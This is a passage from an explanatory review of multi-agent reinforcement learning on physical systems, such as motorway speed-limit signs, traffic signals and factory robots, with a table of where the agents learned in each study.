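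The robot shows that agents can learn separately on a physical system without a simulator or a central trainer. But each module had to learn only one number, and a mistake set it back a few millimetres.

### What has run in the field

The speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 are a much larger test, but their control policy was trained before deployment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System*, trained eight simulated signs using MAPPO with shared parameters. They tested the policy on 34 simulated signs, then installed it on 67 real ones in March 2024. The signs made about 34 million decisions in the next six months.

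Every 30 seconds, software chooses a speed for each sign in turn, starting with the one furthest along the road. The policy bases each choice on readings from nearby sensors and the speed chosen for the next sign ahead. Fixed rules then correct any choice that would break the road authority's requirements. The software runs centrally, although each decision uses mostly local information. None of its published steps updates the policy.

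On signs with the usual 70 mph maximum, the policy's choices needed no correction about 98% of the time over the whole day, but only 87% in the eastbound rush hour. Other signs had lower maximum speeds that the training hadn't included, so the rules had to correct the policy's choices there whenever traffic was light.

Compared with the earlier rule-based system, the learned policy was 14% more accurate at warning drivers of slow traffic and responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay. Crashes also fell by 26%, but this preliminary figure is relative to an earlier period without variable speed limits, so it doesn't show that the learned policy prevented more crashes than the older rules would have.

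Letting these signs explore would be hard to justify. If each of the 34 westbound signs picked one of its five speeds at random 10% of the time, all of them would show their intended speeds at once in only about 6% of updates, before any safety corrections. Engineers instead refine the system between software releases, and there had been 16 releases by December 2024. Each release takes about a month to test, so a fixed policy that needs changing can stay in use for some time.

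Reinforcement learning has a weaker record in traffic signal control. *GuideLight* (2024) reported that no signal controller trained this way had yet run in the real world. One reason was that researchers usually let a controller choose any green phase next, while real signals often follow a fixed order. Later studies have used more realistic controls, but still in simulation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reported average delays 11% to 32% lower than with signals that respond to detected cars. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reported a reduction of 34.4%. Each result comes from a single junction, so neither shows whether neighbouring signals could learn together.

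In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained robots in simulation to share the work of tending several machines. They then ran the policies on physical robots with their arms disabled, so the test covered choosing machines and driving to them safely, but not handling parts. The researchers also examined how sensitive the policy was to the rate at which the robots received new commands, which a simulator can easily get wrong.

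Researchers in energy, wireless networks and ride dispatch have also found ways to avoid experimenting on working systems. *An Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Radio Resource Management* (2025) trains its agents on stored data. The table shows where the agents learned in each application.

| Application | Study | Where the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Motorway speed limits** | Zhang and colleagues | Simulation, then a fixed policy on the road |
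| **Traffic signals** | *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* | Simulation |
| **Factory robots** | Abdalwhab and colleagues | Simulation, then trained policies on real robots |
| **Local energy markets** | *MARLEM* | Simulation |
| **Wireless networks** | *An Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Radio Resource Management* | Stored data |
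| **Ride dispatch** | Li and colleagues | Simulation |
| **Robot arms** | *USER* | Real robots, with pooled data |
| **Modular robot** | Oliveri and colleagues | Real robot, with each module learning alone |

Only the modular robot's agents learned separately on the system they were controlling, and they did so in a laboratory. None of these studies shows several agents learning separately while they operate a public service.
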